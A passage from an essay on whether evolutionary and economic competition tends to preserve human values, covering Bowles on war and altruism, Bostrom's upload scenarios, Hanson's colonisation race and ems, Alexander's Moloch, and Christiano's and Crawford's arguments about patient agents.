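To estimate k, Bowles collected 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic sources on how hunter-gatherers died. War caused about 14% of adult deaths on average, ranging from none at a site in Niger to 46% at one in Nubia. A group loses half its wars on average, so k is twice the share of deaths that war causes.

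Among the Anbara of northern Australia, war caused 4.5% of deaths, so k is 0.09. Genetic data from the region put F at 0.042, and Bowles took n to be 26 and L to be 2. This gives c* = 2 × 0.09 × 2 × (0.042 + 0.038) = 0.029. For the nearby Murngin, who lost about 21% of their people to war, c* is 0.133. Even the lower figure is substantial, because without competition between groups, a cost of 0.03 would reduce altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in 150 generations.

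The figure for L is the weakest part of the calculation. Bowles says there is no way to estimate it for hunter-gatherers, and halving it would halve c*. The skeletons are uncertain evidence too. Archaeologists may be more likely to publish violent graves than peaceful ones, and they can't always tell war from murder within the group. But many deaths in war leave no mark on the skeleton. When US Army surgeons treated arrow wounds in the nineteenth century, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

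Critics also doubt that recent hunter-gatherers are a good guide to the distant past. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* says that it is much debated whether war was constant in the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago. In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, Glowacki describes a long dispute among researchers over whether war is ancient or recent. The review *Intergroup conflict* favours the view that war is ancient, but its opening example, a burial in the Netherlands of twelve people probably killed by a neighbouring group, dates from the Bronze Age, which is far too late to settle the question.

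In *Conflict and social evolution*, Collins asks whether any society killed the women of a defeated rival. If the victors took them as wives instead, many of the losers' genes survived, and competition between groups was weaker than the model implies. Bowles claims only that war may have been frequent enough to support costly altruism, not that it explains how altruism evolved.

If he is right, selection favoured kindness towards the group because it helped the group to defeat outsiders. Conner (2008), in *With Love Comes War*, quotes his suggestion that people became good-natured "precisely because of our warlike nature". Researchers call kindness within the group combined with hostility to outsiders parochial altruism. According to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*, the evidence on whether the two occur together in real societies is mixed. They may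 well be separable, and Bowles says that war "need not be our future". But this kind of selection is poor support for premise 2 where outsiders are concerned, because it depends on their losing.

### Art and humour as costly signals

People also dance, tell jokes and write poetry, which seem to have little to do with survival. Bostrom notes that our Pleistocene ancestors did many such things, so we can't explain them as effects of modern conditions to which humans haven't yet adapted. A common explanation is that they are hard-to-fake signals of qualities that others can't see directly, such as health, intelligence or wealth.

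The peacock's tail is the standard example. Suppose a male gains 5 from attracting a mate, but loses 3 by growing a splendid tail if he is healthy and 8 if he is sickly. Overall, a healthy male gains 2 by growing the tail and a sickly one would lose 3, so only healthy males grow it. The heavier burden on sickly males makes the tail a reliable sign of health, and females do well to prefer it. Wit may work in the same way if a dull person finds it much harder to be funny.

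On this account, art and play, and perhaps consciousness, might have a place even in a far more competitive future. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays evolved to attract mates, but technologically advanced beings might reproduce without sex, for instance by copying themselves as software. Second, they might have ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. A bank deciding on a loan already relies more on account statements than on a Rolex, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly. Third, much display just wastes resources. At their potlatch ceremonies, the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest publicly destroyed great quantities of property while chiefs competed for prestige.

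The point about sex is the easiest to answer, because people also use displays to impress allies and intimidate rivals. Auditing is a more serious threat, since it could replace displays of every kind. The point about waste applies even if display survives, because a signal only has to be hard to fake, which doesn't make it valuable in itself. Bostrom suggests that future signals might resemble the nightingale's song or the toad's croak.

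### Millidge's case for recognisable values

Bostrom's doubts leave open whether a more competitive world would still produce anything humans would recognise as values. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that it could in a talk in San Diego in December 2025, published the following month. He said that humans evolved under Malthusian competition, in which numbers grow until resources run short, so a theory on which such competition destroys all values must be wrong somewhere. He was answering the fear that it would leave only agents bent on power and reproduction.

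Millidge argues that cooperation is a strong way to compete, because a group that works together can beat individuals who fight alone. He uses this to explain several familiar feelings. Affection and friendship attach animals to others who will help them in trouble. Anger makes people punish those who break agreements, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else. He traces play and curiosity to learning by trial and error, which requires an animal to try things it doesn't yet need. Societies later turned these drives into ideals they could teach, such as justice and duty. None of the drives is unique to humans, and Millidge thinks other competing minds might develop something similar.

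He sets six conditions. Power must be roughly equal, so that others can band together against a bully. There must be something to gain from cooperating. Agents must be able to remember one another's behaviour and communicate well. Cheating must be possible, because many of our values exist to prevent it and would otherwise have no purpose. Finally, agents must have limited powers of calculation, because someone who could work out exactly when stealing would benefit them would have no need for the rule "thou shalt not steal".

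Millidge admits that AI systems might not meet several of these conditions, for example because they could read one another's thoughts or merge into a single mind. Replying to comments on the talk, he agreed that competition does not systematically or always produce goodness, but maintained that it can, and that it did in human evolution. He thought cooperation might be a common outcome without including humans or involving values that we would call good.

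This concession is important because cooperation doesn't require affection. Companies keep agreements and protect their reputations without feeling affection for each other. People who cooperate only because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does, whereas friends care about each other for their own sake. If Millidge is right that feelings and rules stand in for calculations that our ancestors couldn't make, then beings that are better at calculating could keep cooperating but lose the affection. Affection might still survive through partner choice, since a partner who really cares is safer than one who is always checking for a better offer, but only if others can tell the difference.

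### When the stronger side has nothing to gain

One reader of the talk objected that competition has produced goodness mainly among humans of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Humans gain much from chickens, for example, but can take it without the chickens' cooperation. The difficult case for everything described so far is an agent so strong that it gains nothing by cooperating with the weak.

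Reciprocity fails in this case, as Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, proved for a standard game. In each round, players receive an income and decide how much of it to put into a common pot. A productivity factor multiplies each contribution, and the players share the result equally. With two players, the factor is between 1 and 2, so contributing makes the pair richer but the contributor poorer. Full cooperation can last only if each player would lose more from the other's future withdrawal than it would gain by keeping its money now. Let e be a player's income and p its productivity, let E and P be the same quantities for the other player, and let d be the chance of another round. The condition is

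d × PE/2 ≥ (1 − p/2) × e

and it has to hold for both players. Hauser and colleagues also had pairs of people play the game online under five arrangements. Applying the condition to their numbers gives the following results.

| Incomes | Productivities | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 25% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 75% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 37% |
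| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 23% |
| 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | Impossible |

Inequality can therefore make cooperation easier if the richer player is also the more productive one. In the experiment, these pairs produced the most wealth, while cooperation quickly broke down when the richer player was the less productive one. But extreme inequality always prevents cooperation. If both players have a productivity of 1.6 and one receives more than 80% of the income, cooperation fails even when another round is certain, because the poorer player has too little to withhold.

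The weak may do better if they can avoid the strong. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, simulated a version of Hawk and Dove in which individuals visit one another and the higher-ranked one wins every fight. If the advantage from rank is small, the population settles on a convention that prevents fights, such as hosts giving way to visitors. If the advantage is large and individuals meet at random, the convention collapses, and in a population of twenty the top half always fight while the bottom half always give way. When individuals can choose whom to visit, most keep to the convention however large the advantage is. A few of the strongest still fight everyone, but hardly anybody visits them.

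This cooperation is modest. Almost everyone learns to visit someone weaker and take the resource, and the convention only ensures that the weaker one gives it up without a fight. In another version of the model, rank depends on past winnings, so bullies whom others avoid eventually lose their power, and long-term inequality disappears. Foley and colleagues regard this feedback as crucial. It works because bullies get their strength from dealing with others, so it offers no protection against an agent that can supply itself.

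The other mechanisms do not offer the weak much protection either. Under Hamilton's rule, a strong agent has no reason to help the weak if they are unrelated to it, and competition between groups gives it none if they add nothing to its group's strength. Millidge accepts that his argument fails for a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. But he points out that an agent can be stronger than any single rival without being stronger than all of them together. The weak may then be safe if they can form an alliance, or if the strong agent wants a good reputation among others who dislike cruelty.

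Many people care for animals that can never repay them. This kindness probably comes from feelings that evolved towards children and friends and now extend to animals too. It is real, and most of us are glad of it, but it uses time and food that could go to relatives and allies. If competition became severe enough, selection would tend to favour people with narrower sympathies.

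## How competition could remove consciousness, leisure and joy

Severe competition might have worse effects than narrower sympathies. Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two futures in which technology keeps advancing and society keeps growing more complex, yet nearly everything that makes life worth living disappears. In one, nobody is conscious, and in the other, conscious beings do nothing but work. Nobody plans either outcome. Some individuals give up something valuable because they are more productive without it, and they spread at the expense of everyone else.

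Both futures involve mind uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Anyone with the file could then copy the mind.

### Minds that outsource themselves

Bostrom's scenario starts with people who upload themselves and make many copies. Advances in neuroscience then let engineers separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and connect modules from different minds. Modules that meet a common standard work together more easily and so earn more. Uploads begin to rent abilities instead of keeping their own. They rent arithmetic first, then language, and finally hire an "executive-module" that scans their goals and makes decisions about their lives. Some uploads would rather do things for themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, but more efficient uploads outcompete them over time.

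This scenario assumes that a human-sized bundle of abilities is not the most efficient one, though Bostrom admits that it may be. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, in which case standardisation could fail. He refers readers to the economics of the firm, which goes back to Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why companies do so much work in-house when they could buy it on the market. Coase answered that buying has its own costs, such as finding suppliers and agreeing terms. Similar costs might make it more efficient to keep a mind's abilities together. But biological minds have never been able to trade parts, so the way human abilities are bundled is weak evidence of which bundles would win if minds could.

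The scenario also makes the large assumption that whatever remains is unconscious. A person who uses a calculator is as conscious as one who does sums by hand. Consciousness disappears only if the systems that plan, remember and decide can all work without it, and Bostrom argues only that we can imagine this. Multinational companies and states are highly complex, he notes, yet we generally assume that they have no consciousness beyond that of the people in them. He calls a world of such structures without the people "an uninhabited society". He objects to this outcome because the machines would have no welfare. He doesn't object to machines replacing humans in itself, because he thinks a mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons.

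*Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) lists the inability to become a mindless outsourcer among the human limitations that now hold back such outcomes. If that is right, people have kept their minds whole partly because they could not take them apart, and better neuroscience would remove that protection.

### Work without rest

In Bostrom's second scenario, uploads stay conscious but lose the activities people enjoy for their own sake, such as joking, dancing, falling in love, playing games and talking to friends. Our ancestors' taste for these activities helped them to survive and reproduce, but Bostrom questions whether it always will. He suggests that the fittest behaviour in future may be ceaseless, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

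Employers have a reason to allow rest and play, since tired workers make mistakes and play teaches skills that turn out to be useful later. That reason would be weaker if workers could be copied. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that emulations (another word for uploads) would be so cheap to copy that it would often be convenient to make one for a task and then switch it off. An employer could save an upload on the morning after a holiday, run a thousand copies for eight hours, delete them, and start again from the saved file. Every copy would remember the holiday and feel rested, but the employer would have given only one holiday, however many days the copies worked.

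Bostrom wants only to undermine confidence in the Panglossian view, not to predict either future. Calling the scenarios far-fetched therefore doesn't answer him. A Panglossian needs a positive reason to expect consciousness and enjoyment to remain useful to those who have them. Costly signalling may be one such reason, though Bostrom doubts that displays would survive if auditing were easy.

### Why we are not already living this way

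Selection may work against leisure, yet people in rich countries have a lot of it. Bostrom attributes this to an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our desires don't match what now increases fitness. Our ancestors had little need for a desire to leave descendants, because wanting sex and caring for the resulting children was enough, but birth control now lets people have sex without having children.

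Bostrom thinks this gap would probably close if technology and society stayed as they are. People might evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control. Culture could close the gap sooner. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control. Hutterite women had nine children on average, according to a 1953 study. If ten thousand people kept up that rate, with no early deaths and nobody leaving, each generation would be 4.5 times as large as the last. Their descendants would outnumber the world's present population in a little over nine generations, or about 230 years.

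The Hutterites also show why such projections are unreliable, because their families have become much smaller since then. But Bostrom's argument requires only that some group keeps having many children and that its children do the same.

### The Malthusian mechanism

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would tend to outgrow its food supply. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) gives the simplest version of the argument, that if population grows exponentially while its resources grow only linearly, population must eventually catch up. According to Bostrom, small families and slow reproduction have prevented this for two centuries, but uploads would reproduce quickly. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to mature, whereas an upload's copy would be an adult at once.

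Suppose that uploads double in number every week while output doubles every four weeks, which is far faster than any economy has ever grown. After four weeks there are sixteen times as many uploads and twice as much output, so income per head has fallen to an eighth. After eight weeks it is a sixty-fourth. More generally, if population doubles in time p and output in time q, income per head after time t is its starting level multiplied by

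2^(t/q − t/p)

and it falls whenever p is shorter than q. Even uploads who began with a hundred times what they needed to survive would be at subsistence in about nine weeks. A guaranteed minimum income would not save them. Bostrom says that with unlimited copying such a programme would quickly go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

The example oversimplifies by treating output as independent of the number of uploads. New copies would also work, and each would need a computer to run on, so the population could not double weekly unless the supply of computers did. More realistically, uploads would compete for jobs by accepting lower pay, and as long as a wage more than covered the rent of a computer, somebody would gain by making another copy. Wages would end up close to that rent, which is still subsistence, although anyone who owned the computers might be very rich.

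Moving into space would only postpone the problem. Because nothing travels faster than light, settlers who leave Earth can reach at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years after t years. If resources are spread evenly, the total within reach grows as t³. Even if population doubled only once every thousand years, it would grow 1,024-fold between year 10,000 and year 20,000, while the resources within reach would grow eightfold. Each person's share would fall to 1/128 of what it was. Slower doubling would delay the fall, but a population growing at any constant rate eventually grows faster than t³. The only lasting solution is for population growth to slow down, by choice or by rule.

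### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and do some things for their own sake. Rivals could outcompete them in two senses. The rivals might take their resources until no eudaemonic agents were left, as usually happens when one species displaces another. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth kept shrinking.

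Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends something on enjoyment and grows by 9%. After a century the second group holds 29% of their combined wealth, and after five centuries about 1%. Yet it never becomes poorer, and in the first century alone its wealth grows more than five thousandfold.

Bostrom still calls this outcome a disaster. Growth of that kind cannot continue forever, and the other group would take stars and planets that eudaemonic agents could have used for something more meaningful. He also doubts that the rich and powerful majority would keep respecting the minority's property. The threat to the minority's property should trouble anyone, but how much the lost resources matter depends on one's ethics. Someone who thinks it important to create as many good lives as possible will see an immense loss, while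 someone who cares only about how well actual people fare may see little wrong, since the minority is prosperous.

### A race for the stars

The economist Robin Hanson had already modelled a race of this kind in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and he was dissatisfied with their assumptions about how aliens would behave. Some had argued from selection to optimistic conclusions. Michael Papagiannis argued that the distances between stars would limit growth, so that only civilisations with non-material goals would survive, and the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could spread. These arguments concern selection between whole civilisations, whereas Hanson looked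 at selection among the colonists once a civilisation has begun to spread.

In Hanson's model, colonists send "seeds" to "oases", such as stars. A seed that lands grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists' wants differ or can change, and that each colony makes its own decisions. He also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. Eventually, the colonists at the leading edge will be those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

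The argument depends on how many of a colony's seeds survive. If a colony launches N seeds and must launch A, on average, for one to arrive, it founds N/A new colonies. Suppose N/A is 3 at the leading edge. A colony there could get ahead of its rivals by launching sooner, before it had grown as much. It would send fewer seeds, but its line would continue as long as at least one arrived. Rivals could then overtake it in the same way. The race stops speeding up only when N/A has fallen to 1 and no faster strategy can keep a line going. Colonies at the edge therefore grow enormously and use what they have grown to make seeds, nearly all of which die on the way.

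Selection would also favour tougher seeds. If the risk of destruction is constant along the way, halving that risk cuts the number of seeds needed for one to arrive to the square root of the original number. If a trillion ordinary seeds were needed, a million would be enough at half the risk, and a thousand at a quarter of the risk.

Hanson compares colonisation to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences would hurry after the frontier instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. Selection would operate at full strength in such a world and would favour little except speed.

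It is less clear how much of the universe would end up like this. Hanson says his assumptions are not the only reasonable ones, and he has not properly considered slower waves of colonists with different preferences, or cooperation among colonies behind the frontier. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected in an email exchange that the pressure would apply only at the borders, so the interior might be relatively untouched. Hanson (1998) replied that he doubted it would stay untouched for long, but said somebody would have to work out a model to see.

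*Space races*, a later paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, raises a different problem with Hanson's model, in which settlers move in short hops and so selection has many generations to act on. If probes could cross much longer distances in one trip, there would be few generations, and the pressures might lead to different strategies. Colonists might also agree on rules before they leave. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

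### The dream time

Hanson's essay *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), which he quotes and reassesses fifteen years later in *Dreamtime Drift*, applies similar thinking to the present. Our distant ancestors lived close to subsistence in a fragmented world with little innovation, and he expects our distant descendants to do the same. We live in a brief period of rapid growth between them, when people are rich enough to hold "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values that matter". A mistaken theory about planting crops could kill a farmer on the edge of starvation, but a rich person with equally mistaken ideas can live happily to ninety.

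On this account, many modern values exist because selection has been weak for a while. That may be true of the preference for small families, but it is less convincing for art and humour. People danced and joked long before they were rich, as Bostrom points out, so life near subsistence must have left some room for fun, at least for humans.

Hanson no longer thinks the essay went far enough. When he wrote it, he had noticed that selection on cultures had weakened, but not that cultures were also changing faster from within. He had also hardly considered how painful a return to stronger selection might be. He now calls the problem cultural drift, meaning change in a culture's values that selection no longer corrects.

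### The age of em

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes in detail a world of competing uploads, or "ems". Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* explains that creating ems would require fast, cheap computers, detailed brain scans and good models of brain cells. Employers would copy the most productive people, so most ems would descend from a few hundred humans. Wages would fall to about the cost of running an em, ems would work for most of their waking hours, and the economy would double every month or so.

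According to *Book review* (2016), Hanson's most uncertain assumptions concern how hard human-level intelligence is to understand. He assumes it is hard enough that engineers will learn to copy brains before they learn to build minds in other ways. That order now looks wrong, since trained AI systems already do a great deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. The book is still useful as a test of premise 2, because Hanson considers what sort of lives human minds would lead under extreme competition.

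Hanson thinks these lives could well be worth living. Ems need not go hungry, fall ill or feel physical pain. They would spend their limited leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, which cost little. Employers would copy people who like working hard. Most humans in history also lived near subsistence, and few seem to have thought their lives worthless.

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) is more doubtful. He warns against imagining how we would feel in an em's place, and he gives little weight to freedom from hunger and disease. In a competitive economy, the owners of capital could adjust an em's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and they would choose whatever mood produced the most work. Most people today report being fairly happy, which suggests that moderate happiness has been adaptive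 for humans, but perhaps for reasons that no longer apply. Cheerfulness might, for example, have shown others that someone was healthy and doing well. If a neutral mood produced better work in beings who had no need to impress anyone, competition would favour it.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), is sceptical that ems would be conscious. If ems have no experiences, their lives are neither good nor bad for them, and Hanson's cities contain no more experience than the world of the mindless outsourcers. Hanson's reasons do not address this objection, because they all concern how pleasant an em's experiences would be. Caplan also rejected the forecast of monthly doubling as an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence. He wished that Hanson had spent far more time defending his foundations, and overall he put the book's accuracy at about the 20th percentile for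 academic work.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander liked the book much more (*Book Review*, 2016). In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says that Alexander accepts nearly all of the book's main analysis. Alexander objects that the scenario isn't strange enough, because ems can be copied as easily as image files yet still live recognisably human lives. Further competition might lead to something like Bostrom's outsourcing.

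Alexander also disputes that a world of contented ems would be good. He grants that it is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds if selection has produced people who really enjoy working eighteen hours a day. But the citizens of *Brave New World* are also well fed, employed and content, and most readers are still horrified. He would defend his own values even if they are provincial. Whether he or Hanson is right depends largely on which sense of "value" one uses. The same is true of any future that is happy but has little room for what people care about now.

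### "Meditations on Moloch"

Alexander had made the general argument two years earlier in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which uses the name of an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children. The essay's central principle, as quoted in the critical reply *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, is that when people compete for one thing, someone will find a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else of value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and those who refuse die out. Once everyone left has made it, their relative positions are the same as before, but all of them are worse off. The process repeats until they have nothing left to sacrifice.

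Alexander gives the example of a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's pollution costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody makes a profit. If every farmer runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. A farmer who then disconnects his filter earns $999, while the others earn $699. Whatever the others do, disconnecting saves him $300 and costs him only $1, so a selfish farmer always disconnects, and if all of them do, profits return to zero.

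Alexander doesn't think competition always goes this far, and he gives four reasons why it often stops short:

- **Spare resources.** People with plenty can afford art, music and philosophy. Here he cites Hanson on the dream time.
- **Physical limits.** Even a slave owner who cares only about profit has to let slaves eat and rest, because exhausted people produce less.
- **Competition to please people.** Companies win partly by giving customers what they want, and politicians by giving voters what they want.
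- **Coordination.** Governments, guilds, religions and friendships can change what it pays to do.

He doubts that any of these is permanent. Spare resources last only until population catches up. Technology can remove physical limits, as it would for the employer who copies a rested worker every morning. Pleasing customers protects only what customers or workers care about, so a rare bird that lives on a coffee plantation may lose its habitat if neither group cares about it. The institutions that coordinate people also compete with one another.

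*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander exaggerates the problem by treating people as purely selfish. People meet repeatedly, care about their families and neighbours and, unlike evolution, can foresee bad outcomes. Workers can turn down the harshest employer if a kinder one offers slightly lower pay. The paper also argues that Alexander conflates different problems, since players in a simple prisoner's dilemma aren't giving up art or love to win.

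These points help to explain why life in present-day societies is much better than the principle alone would suggest, but they are weaker as a forecast. People can turn down a harsh employer because they have savings or other offers, and they care about their neighbours because of feelings that selection could weaken. If a more ruthless type of agent spreads faster, it does not matter that most of the original population would not have behaved that way.

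The reply suggests that making people 95% selfish instead of 100% would be almost enough, but in the fish farm example it would not. A farmer who disconnects his filter saves $299 after allowing for his own pollution, and costs the other 999 farmers $999 between them. If he gives their losses 5% of the weight he gives his own, he counts them as about $50 and still disconnects. He would keep the filter only if he gave their losses a weight of at least about 30%. A law would work better, because even completely selfish farmers would vote to make filters compulsory if that raised their profits from nothing to $700 each. But such a law needs an authority that covers the whole lake, and Hanson's colonists have no such authority at the frontier.

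## Whether selection favours patience over self-interest

Hanson's colonists cannot agree to stop racing because there is no authority at the frontier. But a colonist who cares about happiness could race as hard as the rest and put off happiness until the race is over. The AI researcher Paul Christiano built a general argument on this idea in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present, and thought it a mistake to picture it sliding towards cut-throat competition and vanishing empathy.

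### Why an altruist would compete as hard as an egoist

Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the altruist spends everything on making people happy today, the egoist will expand unopposed and end up with nearly all the resources. An altruist who thinks ahead will therefore survive, gather resources and fend off attackers, much as the egoist does, and spend on happiness later. She might also join others to stop him. If both plan well, they behave alike, so neither spreads faster. The same reasoning holds for almost any aim that concerns the distant future.

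Agents differ in how much they care about the future, and Christiano thinks selection acts on that. Patient investors earn more and eventually own more. People who want to influence the future may have more children. People who care what government will look like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win something today.

Even a small difference in saving decides the outcome in the long run, as with the two groups whose wealth grew by 10% and 9% a year. This holds whether a patient investor plans to leave her fortune to a hospital or spend it on an enormous statue of herself. Christiano concludes that selection favours patience, and that preferences about what happens to oneself will eventually die off.

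The claim that selection favours patience is weaker than premise 2, that selection tends to favour what humans value. On Christiano's account, selection favours distant aims over near ones but is neutral between good distant aims and bad ones. Whether the future is good then depends on what patient agents want at the start.

### Why history looks different

Past evolution has not obviously worked like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. The first is that animals don't plan far ahead by working backwards from a result they want. A sparrow multiplies because its drives lead it to feed, mate and care for its chicks. If it also had an urge to help strangers, it would simply help them, even to its own disadvantage. Organisations seem to behave similarly. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that value something else find it hard to expand as a means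 to it without compromising their values.

The second reason is that people have no reliable way to pass on their values, including the habit of planning for the next thousand years. Parents can extend their influence beyond their own lives only through children, who grow up with values of their own. A founder who wants a charity to last for generations has the same problem. The charity can grow only by hiring staff, who gradually shift its values back towards those of the people available to hire.

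Christiano thinks machine intelligence could change both conditions. If a program or organisation could plan over long periods and directly set its successors' values, it could expand because expansion was useful, without coming to want expansion for its own sake.

These reasons seem plausible, but they also mean that the history of life can't support the argument, which is a prediction about agents that differ from earlier ones in the respects that matter.

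### What patient people want

Christiano's optimism also depends on his guess about people's long-term preferences. He suggests that when people think about the far future, they tend to make judgements that others would praise, and these are mostly kind. He thinks most people would like the future to follow the values they would hold after more thought, and few would want a large fraction of civilisation's resources for themselves. Even someone who cares mainly about one nation wants some people to flourish. Christiano expected that, judged by his own values, a future based on a bargain among humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps 10 times worse than one based on those values, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

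He admits that he drew these impressions mainly from academics and intellectuals. People can also express generous hopes for the year 3000 without giving anything up. Selection for patience would favour those who make sacrifices now for that distant future, and they may be a different group with less generous aims.

Christiano also thought altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. This would require each unit of resources to do more than 99 times as much good under their control as under anyone else's. He thought this because self-interested people have little motive to create large new populations or to make sure that new minds are capable of happiness. They might leave a world of automated systems that experience nothing, or of minds that crave survival but feel no joy. He regards a world with twice as many happy people as twice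 as good. Readers who do not count value that way will think the other 99% matters more.

### How little the delay might cost

The researcher Carl Shulman had made a similar argument about space in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start to spread at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were bound to take almost everything, nobody could do much for the Eudaimonians. But if the two split the universe evenly and without waste, the outcome would be half as good as the Eudaimonians getting all of it.

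Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as fast. They could travel at close to full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within reach, and only then start to make anyone happy. Their probes would need an instruction to do so, but any probe would already have to carry a guiding AI, star charts and a vast store of technical knowledge. He guessed that the instruction might increase the stored data by one part in a billion. Since data would be a small part of the probe's mass, the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a gap much smaller than the random effects of meteorites and uneven distances between stars.

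A handicap of one trillionth is negligible only because the race to settle space ends. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the same handicap would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would surround them. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to reach, so there is a limited region to settle and limited time for selection to act. Having an end point also matters for patience in general. An altruist who spent 1% of her fortune a year would fall behind one who spent nothing, and if there were never a good time to stop saving, a perfectly patient altruist would never help anybody.

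In Hanson's race, probes could store several copies of their instructions and compare them to correct errors, so their aims need not mutate as genes do. The Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed early on, when this helped them claim more, but they would have no reason to burn the last systems they settled.

One reader accepted the logic, as long as the Eudaimonians controlled a large share of the initial frontier, but thought it required a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human that patient. Another reader doubted that anyone would pay to launch probes just to make strangers happy, and pointed out that the settlers might have to use all their resources for defence.

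Shulman's figure of one trillionth covers only the burden of carrying an instruction. It leaves out any disadvantage from acting on good values during the race, such as by refusing to build probes that suffer.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai replied that Christiano's forecast relied on three unstated assumptions. The first is that humans will build agents that plan for the long term and keep their values fixed before much more evolution takes place. The second is that humans will give these agents whatever altruistic values people still have by then. The third is that these agents will outcompete rivals with shorter horizons and drifting values, or at least survive alongside them.

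Christiano agreed that he had not addressed the first two. Values could change in important ways in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the probability that people would manage at between 50% and 90%, mainly because everyone wants the same outcome and no obstacle yet looked clearly too hard to overcome. He thought he had already dealt with the third, because a competitor that can't reason about the future is weak in the long run and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else.

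Wei Dai doubted that everyone wants the same outcome, since many AI researchers preferred to build systems from a "heuristic soup", a mixture of rules of thumb with no stable long-term goal. Wei Dai also restated the third objection, that the agents with stable values and long horizons that humans can build in time may be too inefficient to survive against other designs, even if they could survive without competitors.

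This restatement is harder to answer because Christiano's reply compares an agent that plans with one that does not, and assumes they are otherwise equal. If checking each successor's values takes time and resources, a rival that skips this check may be stronger during the period when influence is easiest to win. Patience would then help only agents that survive long enough to benefit from it.

### Fanatics can be patient too

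In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Crawford (2024) turns the argument into a model to criticise it. He replaces Christiano's altruists and egoists with people who care strongly about the far future and people who don't, then points out that many of those who care about it have terrible aims. Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists have all had a vision of how the world should be and taken opportunities to impose it.

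The model uses the replicator equation, with each group's growth rate representing how well its values spread. An "aligned" group, which cares about the far future and roughly shares Christiano's values, starts at 1% of the population with a growth rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1.

When rates are constant, each group's share after time t is proportional to its starting share multiplied by e^(rate × t). The aligned group grows for as long as its rate is above the population's average, so it peaks when the average reaches 1.5. At that moment, the fanatics' excess over 1.5 exactly balances everyone else's shortfall:

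0.3 × 0.002 × e^(0.8t) = 0.5 × 0.988

This gives e^(0.8t) = 823, so t is about 8.4. The shares develop as follows.

| Time | Aligned group | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | Almost none |

At time 5, the aligned group has grown tenfold and still outnumbers the fanatics. Patience eventually wins in the model, since the short-term thinkers nearly disappear, but by then most of the patient people are fanatics.

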